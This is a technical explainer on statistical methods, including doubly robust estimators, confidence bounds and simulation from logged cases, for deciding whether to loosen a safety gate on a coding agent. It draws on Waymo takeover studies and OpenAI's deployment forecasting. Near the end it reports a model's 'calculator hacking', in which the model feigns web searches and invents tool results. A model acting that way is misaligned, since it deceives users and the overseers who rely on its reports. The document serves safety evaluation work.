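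On Pendigits, with a log of random choices, their version cut the typical error from 0.031 to 0.014. It did less well on a small simulated task that other researchers had designed to suit the direct method. With 512 episodes of that task, the error was 0.06 for the direct method, 0.56 for importance weighting, 0.67 for their version and 0.90 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When the model is already right, the correction adds only noise. Something similar may explain why the doubly robust estimator did not beat the direct one in Landesberg and Narayan's comparison.

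If a company cuts releases of any kind of call that did harm early in a trial, a model fitted to the data will tend to overestimate harm. When the early harm was bad luck, few later releases will correct the estimate, while kinds of call that were lucky early get plenty of further releases to correct theirs. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) simulated the equivalent for rewards in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, using an algorithm that shifted towards whichever treatments looked best. The direct method was badly biased. The doubly robust estimator was unbiased but occasionally far off, because some treatments became very rare and their weights very large. Zhan and colleagues give less weight to observations from periods when the log and the target policy had little in common.

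### AI judges as a source of predictions

Reviewing 12,000 calls by hand is expensive, so an operator will probably want a language model to do it. Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *APRIL*, using hospital records of patients who received potassium or sodium through a drip. They gave five language models a patient's condition and a dose the patient had not received, and asked them to predict the resulting potassium or sodium level in the blood. They converted each predicted level into a score with a fixed formula, then fitted a simple regression to both the real and the predicted scores.

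The predictions helped most where overlap was worst. When the researchers used records of low-dose patients to evaluate high-dose treatment, adding predictions cut the error by as much as 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The predictions helped little when the two groups received nearly the same treatment. The benefit levelled off after roughly 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging two models' predictions was no better than using the better model alone, and different models did best for potassium and sodium.

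Potassium is a favourable case. The researchers chose these treatments partly because doctors have well-established guidelines for them and the body's response is fairly predictable. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, also had to predict only one measurable quantity, and the formula calculated the rest. An operator could divide the work the same way by asking a judge whether a command would delete rows from a production table, then applying the company's own definition of harm. This question is narrower than whether the command is dangerous, and a person can check the answer.

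The CANDOR paper examines how wrong annotations affect the doubly robust estimator, which can use annotations in the model, the weighted correction, or both. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased if annotations are used only in the model, provided that there is overlap and the propensities are correct. If annotations are used in the correction, their errors carry over into the estimate. In the experiments, consistent bias in one direction harmed the estimates much more than random noise did. On the hospital records, with 100 annotations from OpenAI's o1 model, the estimator that used them only in the model had the lowest error. The paper leaves open how best to allocate a limited annotation budget, which *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses.

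When harms are rare, the company should turn a judge's verdicts into rates before using them. Suppose an AI judge flags 1,000 band calls as harmful and catches 100 of the 120 that are. Counting flags gives 1,000 extra harms, four times the ceiling. The doubly robust estimator would correct this to 120 on average, but its standard error would be about 132, compared with 47.7 without a judge. The error is large because 900 of the flagged calls are harmless, and each of those that runs subtracts 20 from the estimate. If the company instead predicts a 10% chance of harm for each flagged call and about 0.2% for each of the others, the standard error falls to 45.7.

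Those rates have to be measured on calls that ran. Allowed calls can show whether the judge is accurate below 0.80, but only released calls can test it in the band, and about 50 of the 600 released calls would be flagged ones.

### Extending the correction to whole episodes

Nan Jiang and Lihong Li carried the estimator over to episodes in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their idea is to work backwards from the last step and treat everything after each action as the outcome of a single decision. Let Q̂(x, a) be the predicted harm from this step to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a and then follows the target policy. Let V̂(x) be the average of Q̂ over the actions the target policy might take. With rₜ the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t, the estimate from that step onward is

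Gₜ = V̂(xₜ) + rₜ × (yₜ + Gₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ))

Gₜ₊₁ is zero after the last step, and G₁ is the estimate for the whole episode.

For a gate, the formula has three cases. At a call outside the band, the ratio is 1 and V̂ equals Q̂, so the predictions cancel and the estimate is the recorded harm plus the estimate for what follows. At a blocked band call, the ratio is zero, so the estimate is V̂. This correctly excludes the rest of the recording, which shows what the agent did after a block. At a band call released with 5% probability, the estimate is V̂ plus 20 times the difference between the harm that followed and the harm the model predicted.

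A good model therefore only partly reduces the large swings that come from multiplied weights. Jiang and Li show that even perfect predictions leave the variance that comes from chance in the outcomes and in what the agent encounters next. They also prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than this when nothing is known about the problem's structure and a situation is defined by its entire history, which is close to the case for agents.

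They tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. The log held 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps in which the car acted at random. With a suitable split of the data between fitting the model and correcting it, the doubly robust estimator beat importance weighting for all four target policies. Splitting wastes data, so they also fitted the model on each half of the log, corrected it with the other half, and averaged the two results. On a simulated sailing problem, self-normalised weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies.

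A third test involved choosing when and how to email potential donors over 22 steps. Jiang and Li had real records but couldn't know a new policy's true value, so they built a simulator from the records and treated it as the truth. They used a variant that corrects the model's predictions of how much donors give, but not its predictions of how their circumstances change. This variant had the lowest error in every comparison. It had an advantage because the model learned how circumstances change in the same way as the simulator. An operator whose model got those changes wrong would have a biased estimate.

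They then used the estimator to decide whether to replace a policy. A program proposed new driving policies from part of the Mountain Car log and estimated their values on the rest. It subtracted a multiple of the standard error from each estimate and kept the old policy unless a new one still had a higher value. The program found much better policies with the doubly robust estimator than with importance weighting, because with importance weighting it could not justify switching to a policy very different from the one that produced the log.

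Most of the proposed policies were good, however, so a reckless rule would also have scored well. Both estimators did best with C at zero, which makes no allowance for uncertainty. When Jiang and Li repeated the test with policies designed to be as bad as possible, smaller values of C led to worse choices. With 5,000 episodes and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance weighting. An operator can run a similar check by submitting some gates that are obviously too loose and seeing whether the approval procedure rejects them.

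### When the model is worth building

For the company's gate, the gain is small. If the predicted risks are correct, the squared standard error of the doubly robust estimate is

SE² = ((1 − p) / p) × Σ h(1 − h)

where the sum runs over the 12,000 band calls. With importance weighting alone, the sum is just Σ h, or 120, which gives a standard error of 47.7. The model that splits the band into 2,000 calls at 5% and 10,000 at 0.2% reduces the sum to about 115 and the standard error to 46.7. Even among the riskier calls, 19 out of 20 are harmless, and the model can't tell which one isn't. When a harmful call happens to run, its residual is still 0.95, and the weight of 20 applies to nearly the whole harm.

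Dividing the two sums shows that the model reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the average risk it assigned to the calls that turned out to be harmful. The last column of the table gives the number of extra random releases that would have improved the estimate by the same amount.

| Model | Average predicted risk of harmful calls | Standard error | Equivalent extra releases |
|---|---|---|---|
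| None | – | 47.7 | – |
| 1% for every call | 1% | 47.5 | 6 |
| 2,000 calls at 5%, the rest at 0.2% | 4% | 46.7 | 25 |
| 80 calls at 75%, the rest at 0.5% | 38% | 38 | 336 |

The second row matches self-normalised weighting, so a company that already uses that method gains even less from the 5% model. Twenty-five extra releases would cause about a quarter of one harmful action on average, which is hard to weigh against the work of building and checking a model. A model fitted on half of the 600 releases would have only about three harmful calls to learn from, so better predictions have to come from reviewers, an AI judge or a sandbox.

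The model's residuals can be small, however, for outcomes that are common or easy to predict, such as the time a looser gate would save or the number of tasks the agent would finish. For these outcomes, a model may improve the estimate far more than releasing a few more blocked actions would.

It also changes if half the harm comes from a few recognisable calls, as in the last row. A model that good would avoid 336 releases and about three harmful actions, but the company could make better use of it in the gate itself. If the looser gate kept blocking those 80 calls, it would prevent 60 of the 120 expected harms and block only 20 harmless calls. Importance weighting alone would then estimate the remaining harm with a standard error of about 34.

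## From an estimate to a decision with stated confidence

The company estimates 120 extra harms per million calls, and its ceiling is 250. But the estimate rests on only six harmful releases, so the company also needs an upper confidence bound, which is calculated so that it falls below the true harm with at most a stated small probability. If the company raises the threshold only when the 95% bound is within the ceiling, a gate whose true harm exceeds the ceiling will be approved at most 5% of the time. The 5% describes the procedure, so it doesn't mean that a particular approved gate has a 95% chance of being safe.

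### Four bounds from the same six harms

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares several ways to put a lower bound on a new policy's reward. Reversing the signs in two of its formulas gives upper bounds on harm.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of cases and the largest value that one case can take. Each of the n = 12,000 band calls contributes its weighted harm, which is 20 for a harmful release and zero otherwise. The largest value b is therefore 20, and the average q̂ is 0.01. With probability at least 1 − δ,

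q ≤ q̂ + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ at 0.05, the bound on q is about 0.233, or 2,800 extra harms per million calls. It is this high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for half the values being 0 and half being 20, although almost all the actual values are 0.

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance s², which here is 0.2:

q ≤ q̂ + √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

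The two added terms come to 133 and 172 harms per million, so the bound is 425.

An exact bound comes from the count itself. If the expected number of harmful releases were μ, how large could μ be before six or fewer became a one-in-twenty event? Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the answer solves

Σₖ₌₀⁶ e^(−μ) μᵏ / k! = 0.05

which gives μ = 11.84. Each release stands for 20 calls, so the bound is 237.

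The bootstrap draws many samples from the log with replacement, each the same size as the log, and recalculates the estimate for each one. The 95th percentile of these estimates is the upper bound. For six harms in 600 releases, the upper bound is 200.

For each bound, the table gives the largest number of harms, out of 600 releases, at which the company could approve the gate. The other columns give the chance of approval for gates with different levels of true harm.

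| Bound | Result with 6 harms | Most harms allowed | Approval if true harm is 60 | If it is 120 | If it is just over 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,800 | never approves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 425 | 1 | 20% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| Exact count | 237 | 6 | 97% | 61% | 3.5% |
| Bootstrap | 200 | 7 | 99% | 74% | 7% |

Of the three bounds with a guarantee, only the exact count meets the ceiling. The bootstrap, which has no guarantee, also meets it, but a company using it would wrongly approve a gate just over the ceiling 7% of the time instead of the stated 5%. A company that calculated all four bounds and reported the lowest would have the bootstrap's error rate, regardless of which bound it named. It therefore has to choose its bound before the releases begin.

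Hanna and colleagues used the bootstrap because exact bounds often require more data than is available. They combined it with models of the environment and tested the resulting bounds on two simulated tasks. These bounds were generally tighter than bootstrap bounds from importance sampling alone, and their error rates were near or below the permitted 5%, except when the log held as few as two episodes. Hanna and colleagues still recommend exact methods when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

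Two of their reassurances don't hold for harm. Importance-weighted estimates tend to be too low when most weights are near zero, which is a safe error when estimating reward but understates harm. Some of the estimators are also biased towards the logging policy's value in small samples, which understates harm again because the strict gate that produced the logs has a lower harm rate than the looser one. If none of the released calls caused harm, no bootstrap sample contains any harm either, and the upper bound is zero.

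The exact count is simple only because every released call has the same weight. In the earlier example with release rates of 10% and 1%, the company could bound each half of the band at 97.5% confidence and add the two bounds. Four harms with a weight of 10 and one with a weight of 100 would give a total bound of about 660.

All four bounds also assume that calls are independent. If the company makes one random draw per session, a single bad session can produce several harms. The analyst then has to count sessions with any harm, and the exact bound limits how many such sessions there are, but not how much harm each one causes.

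### When weights have no useful limit

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds both grow with b, the largest possible weighted return, which can be enormous when weights multiply over an episode. In Thomas and colleagues' 20-step version of Mountain Car, b was about 2.5 billion, but the largest weighted return observed in 100,000 episodes was 316.

They solve this by replacing any weighted return above a cap c with c, then applying the empirical Bernstein inequality with c in place of b. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculated the bound on the rest. This gave a lower bound of 0.154 on a value estimated at 0.191. The value must lie between 0 and 1, so the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound of −129,703 and Hoeffding's bound of −5,831,000 were uninformative.

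Capping harm in the same way would understate it, as clipping does. The operator can instead define reward as 1 minus harm, find a lower bound L on that reward, and use 1 − L as the upper bound on harm. This bound is valid but can be loose. In the running example, it is about 1,580 extra harms, because harmless releases now also have a weight of 20 and chance variation in how many calls ran affects the result. When the largest weight is known to be 20, bounding harm directly is better.

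Confirming a small improvement can require a lot of data, as a test on online advertising shows. Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to records from a large company's website and compared two policies for choosing ads. The old policy earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With 2 million episodes from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, which certified an improvement of less than 1%. Another 3 million episodes raised the bound to 0.0803.

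### Choosing a policy and testing it on separate data

An operator may also want the log to suggest which policy to adopt. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out a procedure:

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using only the training set, find the policy with the best predicted performance among those expected to pass the test.
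3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's value from the test set.
4. Adopt the policy if the bound reaches a minimum declared in advance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the present policy.

For a safeguard, the last two steps use an upper bound on harm and the operator's ceiling.

The company needs the split because searching favours policies that did well in the data by chance. A threshold that looks good partly because few harmful calls happened to run would look good again if the company tested it on the same releases. But splitting makes the test less precise. With 480 of its 600 releases left for the test, the company could approve the gate only if at most four did harm. If the true figure is 120, the chance of approval falls from 61% to 48%. A company that fixes its proposal before collecting data can use all 600 releases for the test.

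In Mountain Car, a search using a bound with a full guarantee never led to a new policy when the log held 50 episodes, but it found improvements with 900. Restricting the search to policies near the current one reduced the number of episodes needed to 400. With a bootstrap bound, as few as 50 were enough. A version of the method that kept collecting data and adopting new policies never adopted a worse one in a small grid world or an advertising simulation. In Mountain Car, it adopted a worse policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the permitted rate was 5%.

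*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work grew into Seldonian algorithms, which let users state which behavior is unacceptable and how often they will tolerate it. The algorithms return a solution only if there is enough evidence that it meets those limits. Later versions cover fairness rules and changing populations.

Baseline bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrap bounds, lets the new policy differ from the present one only for actions that appear often enough in the log. For all other actions, the new policy copies the present one. If the company had released 300 file edits but only five database commands, it might loosen the gate for the edits and keep blocking the commands. This avoids rejecting a whole proposal because of one poorly covered part.

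### Many thresholds and many looks

Thomas and colleagues warn that testing two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one. They put the chance of at least one bad approval over any number of rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

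The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of tests. If the company wants to try ten thresholds, it tests each at 0.5% instead of 5%. The exact bound for six harms in 600 then rises from 237 to 313, and the proposed gate would fail.

Testing the thresholds in order avoids this penalty. If the agent proposes the same calls whatever the threshold, raising the threshold can only add harm. The company can therefore start at 0.81 and work upward, testing each threshold at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. It can approve a threshold whose harm is over the ceiling only if the lowest such threshold passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The company has to fix the order in advance and can't skip a threshold that fails.

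Checking the data repeatedly as it comes in causes a similar problem. Suppose the true harm is just over 250. If the company waits for all 600 releases, it has a 3.5% chance of approving the gate. If it recalculates the exact bound after every release and stops as soon as the gate passes, the chance is about 14%. The gate could first pass after 144 releases, if none has done harm. Continuing to check past 600 releases would raise the chance further.

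An anytime-valid bound or test keeps its guarantee however often the analyst checks the results. One such test works like a bet that the gate is under the ceiling. The company starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.011 after each harmless release and by 0.48 after each harmful one, and approves the gate if the score ever reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if 1% of band calls do harm, divided by its probability at the ceiling, where about 2.1% do. If the true rate is at or above the ceiling, each release leaves the score the same or lower on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most one in twenty.

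Being able to check the results as they come in requires more data. With no harmful releases, the company needs 273 releases to approve the gate this way, compared with 144 for a single planned test. After 600 releases with six harms, the score is only 8.4, and at that harm rate it takes about 840 releases to reach 20. But the company can stop early if the evidence is strong, or continue past 600 without starting again.

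### Severe harms behind a low average

A bound on the harm rate ignores severity, so six overwritten scratch files and six leaked databases give the same 237.

One measure of tail risk is expected shortfall, the average severity of the worst share α of cases:

ES = minₜ { t + E[max(Y − t, 0)] / α }

Here Y is the severity of a call, and the minimum is over possible cut-offs t. An analyst can estimate the expectation with importance weights, but dividing by α magnifies the error in that estimate. With α at 1%, the result depends on the six most severe of the 600 releases. If five have a severity of 2 and one has a severity of 10, the expected shortfall is 3.3, but it would be 1.7 if the most severe call had been harmless. With α at 0.1%, the estimate rests on less than one call.

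Separate ceilings for each grade of severity are easier to interpret, provided the company divides its 5% chance of error among them. But there may be too little data to check the ceilings for severe harms. If none of the 600 releases causes a severe harm, the rate could still be as high as 60 per million calls, by the rule of three. Showing that it is at most one per million would take about 36,000 releases without a severe harm, or 60 million logged calls at a 5% release rate. For harms that serious, it is safer to keep blocking the kinds of call that can cause them.

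### Adjusting the policy instead of approving it

The methods so far accept or reject a policy as a whole. Conformal policy control, from Prinster and colleagues' paper, instead finds how far to move from a safe policy π₀ towards a new policy π₁. It needs logged cases from π₀, and π₀'s average harm must be known to be within a limit α.

1. Define a range of policies between the two. For each action, take the smaller of π₁ and β × π₀, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives almost the safe policy and a large one almost the new policy.
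2. Starting with the smallest β, reweight the logged harms to estimate the average harm of the resulting policy.
3. Add an allowance for the next, unseen case by assuming that it does the greatest possible harm and has the largest weight.
4. Increase β until this adjusted figure exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
5. Run the chosen policy by drawing actions from the safe or the new policy and randomly rejecting some, so that the remaining actions have the right probabilities.

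For the company's gate, this means choosing what share of band calls to let through at random. The allowance counts as a seventh harmful release, so the adjusted estimate for running the whole band is about 140 extra harms. Under a ceiling of 250 extra harms, the method would let the whole band run. Under a ceiling of 100, it would let about 71% of band calls run, whereas a test of the full change would reject the change.

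The figure of 140 is much lower than the exact bound of 237 because it comes with a weaker guarantee. That guarantee limits harm on average over many possible logs and future cases, so the policy chosen from one log can exceed the limit. Seldonian methods limit the probability of approving such a policy. A company making a single decision about a dangerous tool may prefer the Seldonian guarantee, while one that adjusts many minor rules may be satisfied with a limit on average harm.

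The theorem also permits average harm slightly above α:

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the greatest harm in one case, and ε measures how much the chosen β changes when one logged case is replaced. One case can matter a lot when harms are rare. In the example with a ceiling of 100, about 63% of band calls would be allowed to run instead of 71% if there were a seventh harmful release. So the guarantee may be weak for harms as rare as the company's.

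Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which contexts and the consequences of actions stay the same and only the policy changes. Users who change their requests after the gate loosens would break this assumption. The method also requires overlap in both directions between the safe and new policies, so the company would still need random releases.

In one experiment, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and health-care use. The method kept the share of forbidden choices to the 20% limit, and in some cases predictions were better than without the limit. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test problem modelled on molecule design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became invalid. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the program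 wasted fewer attempts. The paper's test on medical answers uses a companion method that filters out doubtful claims rather than adjusting a policy. The limits in the first two experiments are far above a ceiling of 250 in a million. The practical version of the method also approximates the weights that the theorem assumes are exact.

### Intervals that borrow synthetic data

Simulated episodes are easy to produce, and adding them to a small log can narrow the interval around an estimate, but that interval may miss the true value. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PERRY* on simulated inventory, sepsis and robot-control tasks and on hospital records. The intervals they calculated by applying importance sampling to pooled real and synthetic episodes missed the true value in all four cases, including the sepsis task, where the interval was only 0.008 wide.

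Their alternative is a doubly robust estimator in which simulated episodes of the target policy serve as the outcome model. Like Jiang and Li, they fit the model on each half of the log, correct it with the other half and average the two results. Over repeated trials, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. For a second method, which estimates the value from a single starting state, coverage was 92% to 98%.

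The gain in precision depended on the simulator. For sepsis, the interval for the average value was 1.19 wide, versus 1.58 for importance sampling with the usual normal approximation. On the hospital records, where the generative model was poor, both were 1.19. The coverage guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows, and the method still needs overlap. Mandyam and colleagues recommend using whichever valid interval is narrower, the bootstrapped one from real data or their own, but an operator who compares the two before picking one is choosing the bound after seeing the data.

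*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calculates confidence intervals even when the logs have no recorded propensities. It finds the highest and lowest policy values compatible with small changes to the weight of each logged case. It also avoids multiplying ratios over an episode, but it too needs overlap.

### When the test keeps refusing

A common complaint is that tests like these reject almost every policy, and there is some evidence for it. Thomas and colleagues' error rates were far below the permitted 5%, which suggests that their tests rejected many policies that would have been fine. After 10,000 rounds on one of Jagerman and colleagues' text-classification datasets, their algorithm had gained 1,083 correct answers over its starting policy, while the equally safe version without confidence bounds had gained 1,936. After a million rounds, the gap was only about 4%.

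The usual reply is that refusing is correct when the evidence is thin. "No Solution Found" means that there isn't enough evidence in the log to rule out unacceptable harm at the stated confidence, not that the new policy is harmful. The operator can then collect more data or propose a smaller change. A record of safe results without bounds is also weak evidence if most of the proposals were good to begin with, as in Jiang and Li's first test on Mountain Car.

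This reply is right about the exact count but overstates the usefulness of Hoeffding's inequality. With 600 releases, Hoeffding's bound would reject the gate even if none had done harm, so the rejection gives no information about the gate. The company can check for this in advance by calculating the chance that its test would approve a gate worth adopting. If the true figure is 120, that chance is 61% with the exact count and a 5% release rate. A 20% release rate raises it to over 99%, but also raises the expected number of harmful actions in the trial from 6 to 24. If the company isn't willing to cause that much harm, it has to accept a substantial chance of rejecting a good gate. Each such rejection would leave about 11,880 harmless calls blocked in every million.

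## Simulating the looser rule from logged starting points

Reweighting needs some blocked calls to run in production. The alternative is to copy the situation in which the gate blocked a call, let the call run in the copy, and simulate what would have followed. The company could do this for all 12,000 band calls, rather than the 600 that a 5% release would let through, without exposing its users to harm. This removes most of the sampling error, and the remaining error comes from differences between the copy and the real system.

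That difference can reverse the decision. Suppose 120 calls do harm in the simulation, and all of them would also have done harm in reality. The true total is within the ceiling of 250 only if the simulation includes at least 48% of the calls that would really do harm. Simulating each call ten times instead of once would not show whether it includes that many.

### What answers the agent

After each action the agent waits for a result, and in a simulation something other than the live system has to supply it.

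| Source of the result | Advantage | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Real software in a sandbox | Commands really run, so a deleted file is really gone | The sandbox lacks the production database, cloud accounts and colleagues that the call would have affected |
| A language model imitating the tools | It can stand in for services that nobody can copy | It may invent a plausible result that the real service would not have returned |
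| A model of the environment learned from logs | It needs no working software | It has to guess at anything the logs don't contain, and its errors can build up from step to step |

The saved-state reruns in AGENT-RISK used real software. A company can also mix the approaches, for example by running file commands on real copies while a language model simulates a payment service. The results of band calls need the most care, because a harmful call will look harmless if a simulated server returns "permission denied" to a command that the real one would have carried out.

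### Waymo: taking out the safety driver

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has used simulation to study the removal of a safeguard, the trained employee who sat at the wheel during testing and took over when a situation looked dangerous. The takeovers correspond to the band, because the log shows what the employee did but not what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with these safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019.

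Each simulation started from a takeover, using the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and ran the driving software for the next few seconds. The test was whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. This doesn't prove that they would have collided, because other people were reacting to what the safety driver did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing the road, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two collide, although a real driver would probably have braked.

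When the simulated car's path crossed another road user's recorded path, Schwall and colleagues replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. Waymo had calibrated the model on real crashes and near misses. If the two still collided, the researchers estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, 27 in all, led to contact in simulation. In two other cases, a real collision followed the takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so the researchers used the simulated version. That made 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated, so counting only real collisions would have missed them.

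The simulations used the software each car was running at the time. Waymo had newer software, but its engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it, so it would probably have done better on them than on new ones. A company has the same problem if it studies blocked calls to fix its agent and then tests the agent on those calls.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives each road user a single fixed response, so some simulated collisions might not have happened, and some near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted. In one case, the simulated car stopped for a vehicle coming the wrong way, and the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to avoid a collision. The simulations also ignored any second impact after the first.

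Even so, this is a favourable case for simulation, because the simulation had to cover only a few seconds and much of what happens in that time is physics. If a looser safeguard lets through a coding agent's call, the call might cause harm days later, through systems and people that nobody has modelled.

Waymo later used simulated collisions from takeovers to check its library of test scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that 46 (43%) of the collisions the library did not cover involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Logged starting points can therefore expose situations that test writers have overlooked.

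### What happened when the cars drove alone

Waymo now publishes crash rates for its driverless service, which had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

| | Study of 2019 driving | Driverless record to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | part of metropolitan Phoenix, speed limits up to 45 mph | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta |
| Miles | 6.1 million | 271.3 million |
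| Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, per million miles | 1.3, including simulated ones | 0.29 overall, 0.30 in Phoenix |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse, per million miles | none, actual or simulated | 0.01 |

The later airbag rate in Phoenix is less than a quarter of the earlier one. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since eight events in 6.1 million miles give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.6 per million. But the gap doesn't show that the simulation exaggerated the danger, because Waymo has had years to improve its software, the roads and traffic differ, and the researchers inferred the simulated airbag deployments from estimated impacts.

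A fair test would have run the 2019 software without safety drivers for millions of miles, which nobody did. Waymo's cars drove only 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. They had one collision, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind and its airbag went off. One event in so few miles can't confirm or refute a rate of 1.3 per million miles.

The absence of serious injuries in the 2019 data also meant little, because at the later rate of 0.01 per million miles, 6.1 million miles would produce less than a tenth of one such crash on average. Schwall and colleagues said at the time that they had too few miles to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

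Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such rates depend heavily on which crashes are counted. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 64 crashes that police would probably have recorded. That is about 1.3 per million miles, over four times Waymo's airbag crash rate.

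Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. When the company let its cars carry passengers on freeways, it permitted actions that went beyond anything in the 2019 data. By November 2026 it had done this in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes cars repeatedly driving into active work zones and one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic.

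Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once in 2026. The company is still testing with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), so the human safeguard is back on those roads. Simulations that started from the 2019 takeovers could not have revealed the work-zone problem, because those takeovers all happened on slower roads. A crash rate could have missed it too, since a car can drive into a closed work zone without hitting anything.

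### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has used logged starting points to forecast how a new language model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the present model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
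3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add these to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use the share of replies that show it as the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same grading to real traffic and report how accurate the forecasts were.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing tool results. They registered forecasts before the model's release in March, then replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made the final forecasts after the release but without knowing the outcomes.

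Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of change, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | difficult prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
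| Correct direction of change, all sizes | 20 of 27 | difficult prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Closer to the true GPT-5.4 rate, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | previous rate: 3 of 11 |
| Closer to the true GPT-5.4 rate, all sizes | 11 of 20 | previous rate: 9 of 20 |

The method did best on large changes, which matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, its average score was no better than the previous rates' average (p = 0.66). It estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

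The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of about three.

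The coding company's estimate of 120 extra harms could be too low by a factor of almost 2.1 before the true figure passed the ceiling. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts, which is within that margin. But in 5 of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the true rate was more than 2.1 times the forecast. Using the previous model's rates would also have produced five errors that large.

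### Separating a bad simulation from old starting points

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation behaves differently from the live system, or because users' conversations have changed since the log was made. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by rerunning the model on its own conversations.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, against its real traffic | the environment |
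| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 simulated on its own | the starting points |

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

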